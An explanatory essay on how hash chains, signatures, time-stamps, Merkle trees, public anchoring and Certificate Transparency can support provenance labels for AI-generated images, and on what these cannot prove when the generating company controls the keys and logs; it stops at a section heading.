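# Hash-chained time-stamps as labels for AI-generated media, and what happens when the generator holds the keys

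## What a signed and time-stamped label can show

A provenance label is a statement of which device or program produced a picture, sound recording or video, when it did so, and what anybody has changed since. Cameras and editing programs have long stored such details inside files, where anyone with ordinary software can rewrite them. Cryptographic signatures make the rewriting detectable, and companies that run AI models for images, sound and video have begun to sign labels for their own output. Governments increasingly ask for labels too. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists Chinese rules that oblige providers to mark AI-generated content and store log information, and a South Korean law, in force since January 2026, that requires AI services to indicate that a result came from generative AI.

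Suppose a company, the generator, runs an image model, and at 10:00 on 5 May 2026 a customer uses it to make a picture of a flooded railway station. The generator's software hashes the image file and writes a short record containing the hash, the words "AI-generated", the name of the model and the time. It then signs the record and adds it to a log. A week later the picture appears on social media as news. How much can someone who has both the picture and the record learn from them?

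### From a hash to a log

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data. *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, defines a widely used family of hash algorithms. One of them, SHA-256, turns practically any file into 256 bits. The word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash, so the hash in the record can stand in for the picture of the flooded station. Anyone who has the file can recompute its hash, and a match means that it is the file the record describes, bit for bit. If a messaging app recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches, even though the picture looks the same.

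Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not connect the record to the generator. To connect them, the generator needs a secret signing key and a matching public key that it can give to everyone. Software combines the signing key with the hash of the record to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If somebody changes "AI-generated" to "photograph" in the record, the hash changes and the check fails. A successful check shows that the signer held the key, but not whether the signer was the company or a thief.

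A public key is only a number, and a certificate gives a viewer reason to connect it with a name. A certificate issuer checks who controls the key, then signs a small document pairing the key with a name and a period of validity, such as "this key belongs to Example Images Ltd until May 2027". If the key leaks, the issuer revokes the certificate. Checking software should look that up, but some does not. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined Content Credentials, the signed labels that an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has standardised. They found officially conforming tools that still accepted certificates after revocation. Young and colleagues note that an attacker can also sign with a certificate that only appears to belong to somebody else.

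So far, only the generator's own claim supports the time in the record. A time-stamping authority can provide separate evidence. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. The requester sends the authority a hash, and the authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the picture, and the protocol forbids it to examine the hash except to check its length. A token dated 5 May, 10:01, shows that data with this hash existed by then. It does not show that the picture was new, since the generator could have made it in March and requested the token in May.

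One of the main uses of such tokens is to keep earlier signatures valid after a certificate is revoked. If the generator's key is stolen in August and the issuer revokes the certificate, a signature with a token from May still counts because it predates the theft, whereas a signature without a token could be the thief's work. This only helps if the token stays attached. Golaszewski and colleagues found that in Content Credentials the token covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the token, so an attacker can replace it without detection. The scheme also depends on the time-stamping authority keeping its own key secret, since anyone who obtains that key can issue tokens with any date. To tell real tokens from back-dated ones, Adams and colleagues suggest using an audit trail of everything the authority has issued or a second token from a different authority.

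In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it, so record 5 contains the hash of record 4, and record 6 contains the hash of record 5. Anyone who edits record 4 must therefore also update record 5 and every record after it. The generator can do this on its own computers and sign everything again, because it holds the key. An outsider can detect the change only by comparing the chain with an original hash of record 4 or a later record. Publishing the latest hash where the generator cannot alter it is called anchoring, and the blog Decentralized Thoughts traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps of 1991.

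Checking a long chain entry by entry is slow. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, use a Merkle tree instead, and their worked example has seven records. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value remains, the root. To prove that record 4 is in the tree, the log operator supplies three values:

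- the hash of record 3
- the joint hash of records 1 and 2
- the joint hash of records 5 to 7

The verifier hashes record 4 and combines it with these in turn. If H stands for the hash function and h for the hash of the records in the subscript, the calculation is

root = H( H( h₁₂ , H( h₃ , h₄ ) ) , h₅₆₇ )

and a match with the published root proves that record 4 is there. With a million records the operator would need to supply only about twenty values.

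A verifier can also use the tree to check that nobody has changed earlier records. When the log held four records, its root was the joint hash of records 1 to 4. A verifier who kept that root needs only h₅₆₇ to compute the current root. If the result matches the root the operator now publishes, the first four records are unchanged.

A published list with proofs of this kind is an append-only log. The operator can add entries, but cannot change or remove one without producing a root that is inconsistent with earlier roots. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for logs of signed statements, compares registering a statement to visiting a notary. The operator checks that the statement meets the log's entry rules, records it and issues a receipt, which is a signed proof that the entry is in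 the log. The statement may be encrypted, so the operator need not be able to read it. In the example of the flooded station, the generator could attach the receipt to the record.

Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can defeat their checks by showing different people different, internally consistent versions of the log. They conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism lets them compare the versions they have seen.

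### Five questions about one picture

A viewer who comes across the flooded station may want to know several things, and the tools help with only some of them.

| Question | Tools that bear on it | What the viewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the record? | Hash and signature for one record; hash chain or Merkle tree for the log | For the log, an outsider who kept an earlier hash or root |
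| Who signed it? | Signature and certificate | The certificate issuer's checks, and the signer's care with the key |
| When was it made? | Time-stamp; anchoring | The authority's clock and honesty, or the place of publication |
| Is what it says true? | None | The signer |
| Does the log hold every output? | None | The generator |

A valid signature cannot show that a label is true, because a signing key produces an equally valid signature for "AI-generated" and for "photograph". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* demonstrates this with C2PA labels.

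*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a deceptive label on a generated image that differed from an honest one only by omitting the field that discloses AI origin. The standard does not require that field, and the deceptive label passed as cryptographically valid.

An accurate record of a file's history does not establish that its content is true. Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish this history, which they call provenance, from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents events. A photograph of a real flood in 2019, correctly signed by the camera, becomes misleading when somebody posts it with the caption "this morning". *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), on the risks of realistic image models, calls for independent corroboration of both the event and the caption, even when the label checks out. Young and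 colleagues rely on the signer's reputation, saying that viewers should trust the content only as far as they trust whoever signed it.

The labels also cannot show that the record is complete, because software can hash only what somebody gives it. If the generator had not recorded the picture of the flooded station, the next picture would have become record 4 and every proof would still have worked. Numbering the records would not reveal the gap, because the generator assigns the numbers. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the evidence that different methods can supply, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a signed edit history can be authentic and still omit the event in dispute.

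### Six roles, often one company

The example has involved six roles:

- the generator, which runs the model and produces the picture
- the signer, which holds the signing key and vouches for the record
- the certificate issuer, which connects the key with a name
- the time-stamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time
- the log operator, which stores the records and issues receipts
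- the verifier, which may be a viewer, a newsroom or a platform's software

Six separate organisations could fill these roles, but in the central case for AI-generated media, one company makes the content, signs the record, sets the clock and keeps the log. OpenAI already combines several of the roles. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, it attaches signed C2PA labels and a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels, to supported outputs, and it also provides a service for verifying them. Adams and colleagues expressly allow an organisation to run its own time-stamping authority for internal purposes. The certificate issuer may then be the only independent party, and it vouches for the name on the certificate rather than for any particular record.

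Letting the generator hold the keys is practical because it is the one party sure to be present when the model produces a picture, so it can label the output easily and without guessing. But holding the keys also lets it mislead people without breaking a hash or stealing a key. It could state something false, such as that the picture of the flooded station came from a camera. It could leave the picture out of the log, or leave an awkward fact out of the record. It could back-date a record by setting its own clock to last year before signing. It could show a regulator a log that contains the picture and a newspaper a log that doesn't. It could also disown a genuine record by saying that a thief had its key that day, a risk that Adams and colleagues' protocol leaves to a separate policy on how long signers have to report a compromised key.

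### When the label is missing

A missing label does not show that a picture is real. If the picture of the flooded station has no label, it may be a real photograph, but it may also come from a generator that never labeled it or from a different model whose owner labels nothing. The label may also have been lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip Content Credentials. Young and colleagues give the result "indeterminate" when a check finds neither a signed label nor any other trace that leads back to one.

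Labelling synthetic content differs from certifying real photographs in who wants the mark to stay. Someone passing off a generated picture as news has a reason to remove its "AI-generated" label, and can do so with a screenshot, while a photographer who wants to be believed has a reason to keep a certificate. A forger who wants a certificate has to obtain a valid signature, which is harder than deleting one. Young and colleagues argue that "certifying reality itself" must be a priority as synthetic media multiply, but they also warn that viewers may dismiss genuine photographs that have no certificate.

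People seem to draw conclusions from a missing label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, as intended. They also made participants more hesitant about true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The human-made images rightly had no AI label, so this last effect does not depend on anybody removing or forging one. The experiment measured stated belief in an online survey, so the size of the effect on a real news feed is uncertain.

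## Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps of 1991

A generator that sets its own clock can back-date a record before signing it, and the signature will still verify. Haber and Stornetta, two researchers at Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey, took up this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They asked how anyone could trust the date on a digital file if the time-stamping authority might be helping the file's owner to cheat. One of their examples was an inventor who needs to prove when an idea was first written down. The usual evidence is a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, because squeezing in an earlier entry would leave marks on the paper. A digital file can be changed without leaving any such marks.

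Haber and Stornetta began with the simplest arrangement, where the authority keeps a dated copy of every document. This reveals the contents to the authority, requires a lot of storage and fails if the authority loses the copy. The client can avoid these problems by sending only a hash and getting back a signed note of the hash and the time, which is essentially the procedure that Adams and colleagues standardised ten years later. But a dishonest authority can still sign whatever date its client asks for. Haber and Stornetta wanted a scheme in which the authority could not issue a false date even if it tried.

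### Four requests in a chain

An authority cannot know in advance who will send it requests, or which hashes they will submit. Haber and Stornetta's linking scheme uses this by putting part of each certificate into the next one. When client idₙ submits the hash yₙ at time tₙ, as the nth request, the authority signs the certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

in which the last item, the linking information, comes from the request before:

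Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Once the next request has come in, the authority also tells the client who made it. Suppose that four people submit documents one morning.

| n | Time | Client | Hash | Linking information in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | Ana | y₁ | L₁, a starting value |
| 2 | 9:10 | Ben | y₂ | L₂ = (9:00, Ana, y₁, H(L₁)) |
| 3 | 9:20 | Chloe | y₃ | L₃ = (9:10, Ben, y₂, H(L₂)) |
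| 4 | 9:30 | Dev | y₄ | L₄ = (9:20, Chloe, y₃, H(L₃)) |

At 3:00 p.m. Ben bribes the authority to certify a different contract as of 9:10. The authority can sign a new certificate number 2 with the new contract's hash. But anyone who doubts that certificate can ask Chloe for hers, which contains the old hash y₂.

Now suppose that Ana cheats and Ben helps her by swapping his certificate for a new one. Chloe's certificate still contains H(L₂), and L₂ includes Ana's original hash. To match Chloe's certificate, the authority would need a different L₂ with the same hash value, which nobody can feasibly find. If Chloe helps too, Dev's certificate exposes all three in the same way.

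Forward-dating fails because a certificate with a future time must contain a hash that has not yet been sent. For Ben to get a certificate at 9:10 that carries the time 9:30, it would have to include Chloe's. Decentralized Thoughts points out that this argument holds only if future requests are unpredictable and outside the authority's control.

The hashes fix the order of the requests but not their times. In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues warn against assuming that tₙ is the real time of submission. A client who checks the clock on receiving a certificate will notice a gross error. To date other people's documents, Buldas and colleagues suggest submitting a long random number and noting the time oneself. Someone who does this at 9:15 by their own watch knows that Ana's and Ben's documents existed by then, and that Chloe's and Dev's requests came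 later, whatever times the authority recorded.

This relies on clients keeping their certificates. In a second version of the scheme, each certificate contains linking information from the previous k requests, and each client learns the names of the next k clients. A challenger then needs to find only one of those k clients who still has their certificate.

Haber and Stornetta acknowledge one remaining attack, a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". To back-date Ben's contract, the authority invents a second Chloe, a second Dev and as many other clients as it thinks necessary, and gives them all certificates that fit together. The real Chloe's certificate would expose the fraud, but the false certificates do not lead to her. The challenger goes from one invented client to the next until they reach someone they have reason to trust, or give up. Buldas and colleagues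 observe that anyone can produce such a chain, and that checking one can take as much work as making it.

### A generator with no other clients

If the generator is its own time-stamping authority and nobody else uses the service, it submits every hash and holds every certificate. It also controls all the future requests, whose unpredictability was supposed to prevent forward-dating. No independent client can be asked to confirm the chain, so a fake chain is as good as the original, and the only obstacle to making one is computing time.

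That time is short. For example, a log might hold one billion records of 576 bytes each, where every record contains the hash of the one before and the generator signs each record's hash. To change the first record without breaking the chain, the generator has to compute a billion new hashes and signatures. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives 2.33 processor cycles per byte for SHA-256 on messages of this length, on a 2023 Intel laptop processor listed at 1.2 GHz. For Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, lib25519 (2026) gives 27,407 cycles per signature on the same type of core.

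| Work | Cycles per record | A billion records on one core at 1.2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 1,342 | 19 minutes |
| Signing | 27,407 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Both | 28,749 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The hashing has to run in sequence, but the generator can divide the signing among several cores, and with four of them the job takes less than two hours. With OpenSSL, a more widely used library that needs about 103,000 cycles per signature, one core would take a day. Ed25519's designers measured 109,000 signatures a second even on an old quad-core processor, which would sign a billion messages in about two and a half hours. Reading and writing 576 gigabytes of records would add to these times. Still, a company that can afford to run an image model could rewrite its entire history overnight, and an outsider who saw only the new chain would find every link and signature valid.

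Customers might catch it. If the label on each picture includes the record's number and link, anyone who keeps the file has, like Chloe, a piece of the old chain that doesn't match the new one. But few customers would think of their downloads as evidence, and the generator holds the list of people to ask.

### Publishing the latest hash

Anchoring prevents a generator from rewriting most of its history, but it doesn't make the remaining records harder to rewrite. Suppose a generator makes ten million pictures a day and prints its latest hash in a newspaper every Sunday. On Wednesday evening it can still rewrite everything since Sunday, roughly 30 million records, in about twelve minutes on one core. If it changes anything older, the new chain no longer leads to the printed hash, and faster computers do not help. Hourly publication would leave only about 400,000 records exposed at any moment,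 though rewriting those would take just ten seconds.

A published hash is of little use if checking a record against it means following millions of links. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this with Merkle trees. They imagined "an immense flood of banal transactions" whose owners all want them in the historical record. They compared their solution to a tournament in which only the final winner, the root, has to be published. Checking one document among a billion then takes 30 hashes, which fit in a kilobyte.

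Trees are faster, but Buldas and colleagues note that a tree does not establish the order of the documents inside it, so clients have to trust the authority about which of two documents in the same round came first. Bayer and colleagues recommend a plain chain where the exact sequence matters, as in a laboratory notebook. They also sketch a combination that would suit a generator well. A company links its own accounting records in a chain and sends the last hash of each period to a service that a group of organisations maintains. The service gathers these hashes into trees, and several members of the group witness each root.

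Haber and Stornetta began printing roots before they had a product to sell. In June 1994 Haber wrote that they had published one every week for more than two years in the national edition of the Sunday *New York Times*, among the public and commercial notices. His message survives because May (1994), in *coming soon*, forwarded it to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. By then Bellcore had spun off a company, Surety, to sell time-stamping. NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* quotes Haber as saying that every bit of the printed number depends on every request Surety has received since 1995.

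Customers can check a time-stamp without Surety. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, they need only their certificate and the number printed in the newspaper, which libraries all over the world keep. Surety also claims that nobody, including Surety, can back-date a time-stamp. This is true for any week whose number has been printed. During the current week, the protection comes from the certificates that other customers already hold, so a generator with no other customers lacks it. According to *Decentralized Thoughts*, the scheme also requires that Surety not refuse anyone's requests, and that the newspaper last and show every reader the same number.

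Bitcoin's public ledger is another place to publish. OpenTimestamps, a free system that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, gathers the hashes that people submit each second into a Merkle tree, then combines many such trees into a single Bitcoin transaction. The finished proof lists the operations that lead from the file's hash to a block header, an 80-byte summary of one block of transactions. Every header includes a time, which Todd considers very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. This is precise enough to show that a picture existed before last year's election, but not to show which of two pictures from the same morning came first.

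A user gets a provisional proof in about a second, then relies on the OpenTimestamps servers to complete it, which takes a few hours. Anyone with a copy of the Bitcoin ledger can then check the proof without relying on anyone else. A server failure or a dishonest operator can keep a user from getting a complete proof but cannot produce a forged one. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd anchored 750 million of the Archive's files this way, so that even the Archive cannot alter them unnoticed. According to slides from SFSCON (2025), a free-software conference, dozens of companies use the system.

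Rewriting an old Bitcoin block would cost far more than rewriting a private chain, which one laptop could do overnight. *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, a blog post by dshr (2025), quotes Farokhnia and Goharshady's estimate that controlling most of the network's computing power would cost roughly $6.77 billion. The two researchers also argue that an attack can succeed with less than a majority, so the actual cost could be lower.

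A generator can get around anchoring by preparing several histories in advance. Todd gives the example of someone who foresees a quarrel about a chat log, time-stamps two conflicting versions, and produces the convenient one a year later. A generator could keep one chain that labels the flooded station from the opening example "AI-generated" and another that labels it a "photograph", and anchor both every hour. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, the servers are free and require no registration. A bare hash also doesn't reveal whose it is. Two rival series of newspaper notices under the company's name would be much easier to spot. The generator could offer the same assurance on Bitcoin only by announcing beforehand the one address from which it will publish.

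Published hashes can also help an honest company defend itself. Buldas and colleagues describe how an authority can prove that it did not issue a particular time-stamp in a given round. The authority hands over all the time-stamps from that round, and the challenger checks that they lead to the published value and that the disputed one is not among them. A company accused of generating a picture last Tuesday could disclose that day's records in the same way. This would prove only that the picture is not in the log, so the accuser could still reply that the company made it without logging it.

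### Witnesses chosen by the hash

Haber and Stornetta's second scheme has no central authority. The client feeds the document's hash y into a public program G, which stretches it into a list of k client numbers that nobody could have predicted:

G(y) = (id₁, id₂, …, idₖ)

The client sends the hash to these k people, and each signs it together with the current time. The k signatures form the time-stamp. Someone who wants a false date needs all k people to lie but cannot choose them, because the hash determines the list. Their only option is to alter the document slightly, compute the new hash, and check whether everyone on the new list is an accomplice.

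If a fraction e of all clients is dishonest, the probability that a list of k clients contains only dishonest ones is eᵏ, so the forger would have to try e⁻ᵏ versions of the document on average to get such a list.

| Dishonest fraction e | Signers k | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴ |
| 0.9 | 80 | about 4,600 |
| 0.9 | 527 | about 2⁸⁰ |
| 1 | any | 1 |

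The scheme tolerates a lot of dishonesty if k is large enough. The last row describes a dishonest generator that supplies all the signers. If it split its signing key among 80 of its own servers, the 80 signatures would add no security.

Haber and Stornetta add that a forger has to come up with a plausible document for every try. This hardly hinders a forger of images, because changing one pixel gives a new hash and an image that looks the same. A generator could try 4,600 versions in moments. The scheme also needs a trustworthy directory of signers. If the generator can enrol people who do not exist, it can raise e towards 1 without corrupting anyone.

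Getting 80 strangers to sign at once is awkward, so Haber and Stornetta suggest accepting fewer replies from a longer list. Having them sign every picture would be impractical at ten million a day, but they need to sign only the root of each tree, as in Bayer and colleagues' combined design. With one root an hour, that would take 80 signatures an hour however many pictures the generator made.

### Dating the picture itself

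Linking does not stop anyone from submitting an old document as new, so Haber and Stornetta conclude that a time-stamp is generally evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. They make an exception where stamping is part of creation. Their example is a telephone switch that needs linking information from the previous call before it will connect the next one, and passes on new information when that call ends. Each call then has a fixed place between its neighbours, so nobody can claim that it happened earlier or later.

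Someone writing a letter cannot easily arrange this, but a generator could, because its software is running when the picture is made. Many image models build a picture from random starting numbers. Before generating the picture of the flooded station, the software could derive those numbers from the newest Bitcoin block, whose hash nobody could have known an hour earlier. Once the picture was finished, the software would hash it into the log and anchor the log soon afterwards. If the model always produces the same picture from the same instructions and starting numbers, an auditor with access to the model could repeat the run. A match would be strong evidence that the picture was made after the block, and the anchor would show that it was made before the next published hash.

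Copying the block's hash into the record would be simpler but would prove less. Buldas and colleagues describe a similar method for signatures, in which the signer obtains a time-stamp on a random number, includes that time-stamp in the document, signs the document, and then time-stamps the signature. The two time-stamps show that the signing happened between them, but the document may have been written years earlier. In the same way, a generator could take a picture from March, write a record in May that includes a block hash from that month, and pass the picture off as new.

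Haber and Stornetta warn that a chain places a document only between the requests just before and after it, so the method works best for busy services. At ten million pictures a day, neighbouring records are on average less than a hundredth of a second apart. But if all the neighbouring records belong to the generator, an outsider can't rely on that precision and can only place a picture between one public value and the next.

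### Records nobody had reason to falsify

Many people care less about a document's date than about whether anyone has tampered with it. Haber and Stornetta argue that time-stamps can also help show that a document is unaltered, if the knowledge or motive needed to tamper with it arose only long after it was created. They call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". For example, a company that produces thousands of documents a day does not know which few will turn out to be incriminating. If it routinely time-stamps them all, it cannot later change the incriminating ones without detection. It needs only one time-stamp a day if it collects each day's hashes in a log and time-stamps the log every evening. The log would also expose the destruction of a document.

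Haber and Stornetta expected most photographs, recordings and videos to qualify, and thought that time-stamping could help to tell an original photograph from a retouched one. They conjectured that no purely algorithmic method could add more credibility to a document than time-stamping does. This is reasonable for a press photographer's pictures, since few people retouch a photograph before they know that it matters. With AI-generated media, the picture and the generator's record of it need to be considered separately, because one may qualify when the other does not.

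Someone who orders a picture of a flooded station to pass it off as news has a motive to deceive before the picture exists. A time-stamp taken one second after the model finishes is accurate, but it does not make the picture more credible as a photograph. An older time-stamp does not help either. Todd describes a digital currency that cited its two-year-old community as proof of good faith, and remarks that two years would have been enough time to prepare valid time-stamps for a history the public never saw.

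The generator's record of the same picture is more credible. On the morning of 5 May, the picture of the flooded station is one of ten million, and the company has no particular reason to misdescribe it. A week later, the picture has caused a panic and the company would prefer to have had nothing to do with it. If it has anchored its log by then, it can no longer change the record without detection. The interval between anchors therefore has to be shorter than the time a picture takes to become notorious, and a weekly newspaper notice is probably too slow for a convincing fake of a breaking event.

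But a generator can predict more about which records will matter than the company in Haber and Stornetta's example could. It could run software that screens requests before the model acts on them, and that software can also help predict which outputs will cause trouble. A dishonest company could use it to leave every picture of a politician out of the log, or to falsify those records as it wrote them. Some facts are also awkward from the first day, such as a model's imitation of living artists, and a company could hide them in every record by default. The argument from tamper-unpredictability therefore applies to the generator's routine records of unremarkable requests, some of which unexpectedly become important. It gives little reason to trust records that the company could have recognised as sensitive when it made them.

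### When keys leak and hash functions fail

Records of synthetic media may have to serve as evidence for decades, and signing keys seldom stay secure that long. Haber and Stornetta remark that the links in their chain constrain the time even without signatures. Someone who steals the authority's key can sign a certificate dated last year, but that certificate will not link to the hash published in last year's newspaper. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta stress that the tree version needs no trusted agent or secret key, only a sound hash function and reliable access to the published values.

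A linked time-stamp can therefore keep a signature valid after its key leaks. An authority's token can do this too, but it relies on the authority's own key. A linked time-stamp also protects against a later weakness in the signature algorithm, if the generator anchored the record and signature together before the weakness appeared. The same applies to Content Credentials, whose certificates expire.

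Hash functions can also be broken. If that happens to the one behind a time-stamping scheme, every earlier time-stamp comes into question, because a forger might now find a second document that fits an old hash. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic payments, where transfers made before the authentication function was broken remain valid.

Haber and Stornetta proposed that as soon as a hash function begins to look weak, the holder of an old time-stamp should renew it by submitting the certificate to a new service that uses a stronger function. Bayer and colleagues corrected a mistake in this method a year later. The old certificate contains only the document's hash under the old function. If the holder renews the certificate alone, a forger who later finds a different document with the same old hash can attach the renewed certificate to it, and the false document will pass the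 check. The holder must therefore submit the document and the certificate together, so that the new function covers the document's content and the false document fails.

This became less theoretical in December 2026, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so the public cannot tell whether the weakness concerns signatures, hash functions or something else. Renewing a time-stamp after a break has become usable is too late, because by then a forger could have made the old certificate.

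Renewal is harder for a generator than for an archive, which has the documents and can hash them again. A generator that keeps only records, to save storage or protect its customers' privacy, has a billion old hashes and no pictures. It can renew its log, but the link between each record and its picture would still depend on the old hash function. Only people who kept the original files could repair that link, one picture at a time. The generator could reduce the risk at the start by hashing every picture with two unrelated functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both. At the speeds measured above, a second hash would add very little to the time needed to make the picture.

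## Certificate Transparency and WoSign's back-dated certificates

Anchoring stops a generator from rewriting old records, but the generator alone still decides what enters its log and what date each record has. Companies that issue web certificates once had the same freedom. When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate for its domain name, and the browser accepts it if the signature traces back to an issuer on the browser's built-in list. Almost any issuer on that list can sign a certificate for any domain, so a careless or corrupt one could give a stranger a valid certificate for the bank, and the bank might never find out.

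Certificate Transparency, which Google invented, collects certificates in public logs. By March 2021 the logs held more than 12 billion of them. If an issuer signs a bad certificate, the bank can find out by searching the logs for certificates that it never ordered, or by having a service called a monitor do so. Laurie and colleagues stress that logging does not prevent an issuer from signing a bad certificate. Anyone may submit a certificate, but to keep out junk, a log accepts only certificates that lead back to an issuer on its approved list.

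### Proofs on a tree of eight certificates

Suppose that a log holds eight certificates in a Merkle tree. To prove that certificate 6 is there, the operator sends h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄, and the verifier combines them with h₆ in the same way as for the log of seven records earlier:

root = H( h₁₂₃₄ , H( H( h₅ , h₆ ) , h₇₈ ) )

This is called an inclusion proof. The log's software puts the byte 0x00 in front of each certificate before hashing it, and 0x01 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, the operator could present the 64 bytes of h₅ and h₆ as a log entry.

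A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose that a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the monitor uses them to compute both roots:

old root = H( h₁₂₃₄ , h₅₆ )

new root = H( h₁₂₃₄ , H( h₅₆ , h₇₈ ) )

The first result must match the saved root, and the second must match the root the operator now publishes. Both calculations use h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆, so if both results match, the first six certificates are the same in both trees. If the operator had removed certificate 3, h₁₂₃₄ would have a different value in the new tree, and no three values would pass both checks.

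In a log of a billion entries, the 30 hashes of an inclusion proof take up 960 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Even proofs this small can add up to a lot of data when many users need them repeatedly. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* considers a messaging service with a billion users who each check their own entry in every new version of a log. If 10,000 users a day changed their keys, and each change produced a new version, the service would have to send 111 gigabytes of proofs every second. Consistency proofs avoid this because one proof covers every earlier entry.

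### Signed certificate timestamps

A website that needs a certificate cannot wait for the log operator to rebuild the tree, so the log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT contains the current time and a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. Chrome and Safari require at least two SCTs.

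The issuer normally puts the SCTs inside the certificate, but the log's server can't sign an SCT until it has received the certificate. The issuer therefore first submits a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. When the SCTs come back, the issuer adds them to the final certificate and signs it.

A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is only a log operator's promise to add a certificate to the log, and the operator may break it. Anyone who holds an SCT can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot supply the proof, the SCT is signed evidence against the operator.

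An SCT inside a certificate also sets an earliest date for the issuer's signature. If the SCT is dated 18 January, the issuer cannot have signed the finished certificate on 17 January, unless the log's clock was wrong. Exposing a back-dated signature requires an earliest date, and an ordinary time-stamp on a finished document gives only a latest date.

### Split views and witnesses

A log operator colluding with a corrupt issuer can use a split view, keeping two versions of one log, each internally consistent. The operator shows browsers a version that contains the false certificate for the bank and shows the bank's monitor one that omits it. Since a log of a given size can have only one root, two different roots for the same size, both signed by the operator, prove the fraud to anyone who compares them.

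Browsers are badly placed to do this comparison, because a browser that queried a log about every certificate it received would reveal to the log's operator which sites its user visits. Independent witnesses, which are servers that store the last root they signed for each log, can do it instead. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. An honest witness therefore signs roots from only one version of the log, and browsers can refuse any root that lacks enough witnesses' signatures.

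How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. Suppose that there are n witnesses, that f of them are corrupt and that browsers require t signatures. The corrupt witnesses can sign both versions, but each honest witness signs only one, so the operator can collect at most n + f signatures in total. Two versions need 2t. A split view is therefore impossible if

2t > n + f

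If one of five witnesses is corrupt, requiring three signatures is not enough. The operator can get a different pair of honest witnesses to sign each of two conflicting versions of the log, and have the corrupt witness sign both. Requiring four signatures prevents this.

A witness takes few resources to run because it stores only one root for each log. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists several witnesses that the company runs as a courtesy to other developers. But a witness doesn't need to receive the certificates, so it cannot detect whether the log's operator is withholding one from the public. A mirror can detect this because it keeps a full copy of the log.

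*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which each certificate issuer keeps its own log, much as a generator might. The design is meant to save space, because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. Under the present system, a certificate with two SCTs would carry 7,260 bytes of them. Under the proposed one, the issuer enters the certificate's details in its log, signs the log's root and sends it to outside cosigners, which may be witnesses or mirrors. The browser rejects the certificate unless enough cosigners have signed.

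The issuer could still send different versions of the log to different cosigners, so Benjamin and colleagues want monitors to compare the roots each cosigner has signed. The issuer could also refuse to disclose an entry. If browsers require a mirror's signature, they will reject a certificate that no mirror has seen. If they accept signatures from ordinary witnesses, monitors will still notice that the log has an entry they cannot read, and browsers can then block its serial number. A company can therefore log its own work without being able to hide much, but only if browsers reject whatever the cosigners have not signed.

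### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

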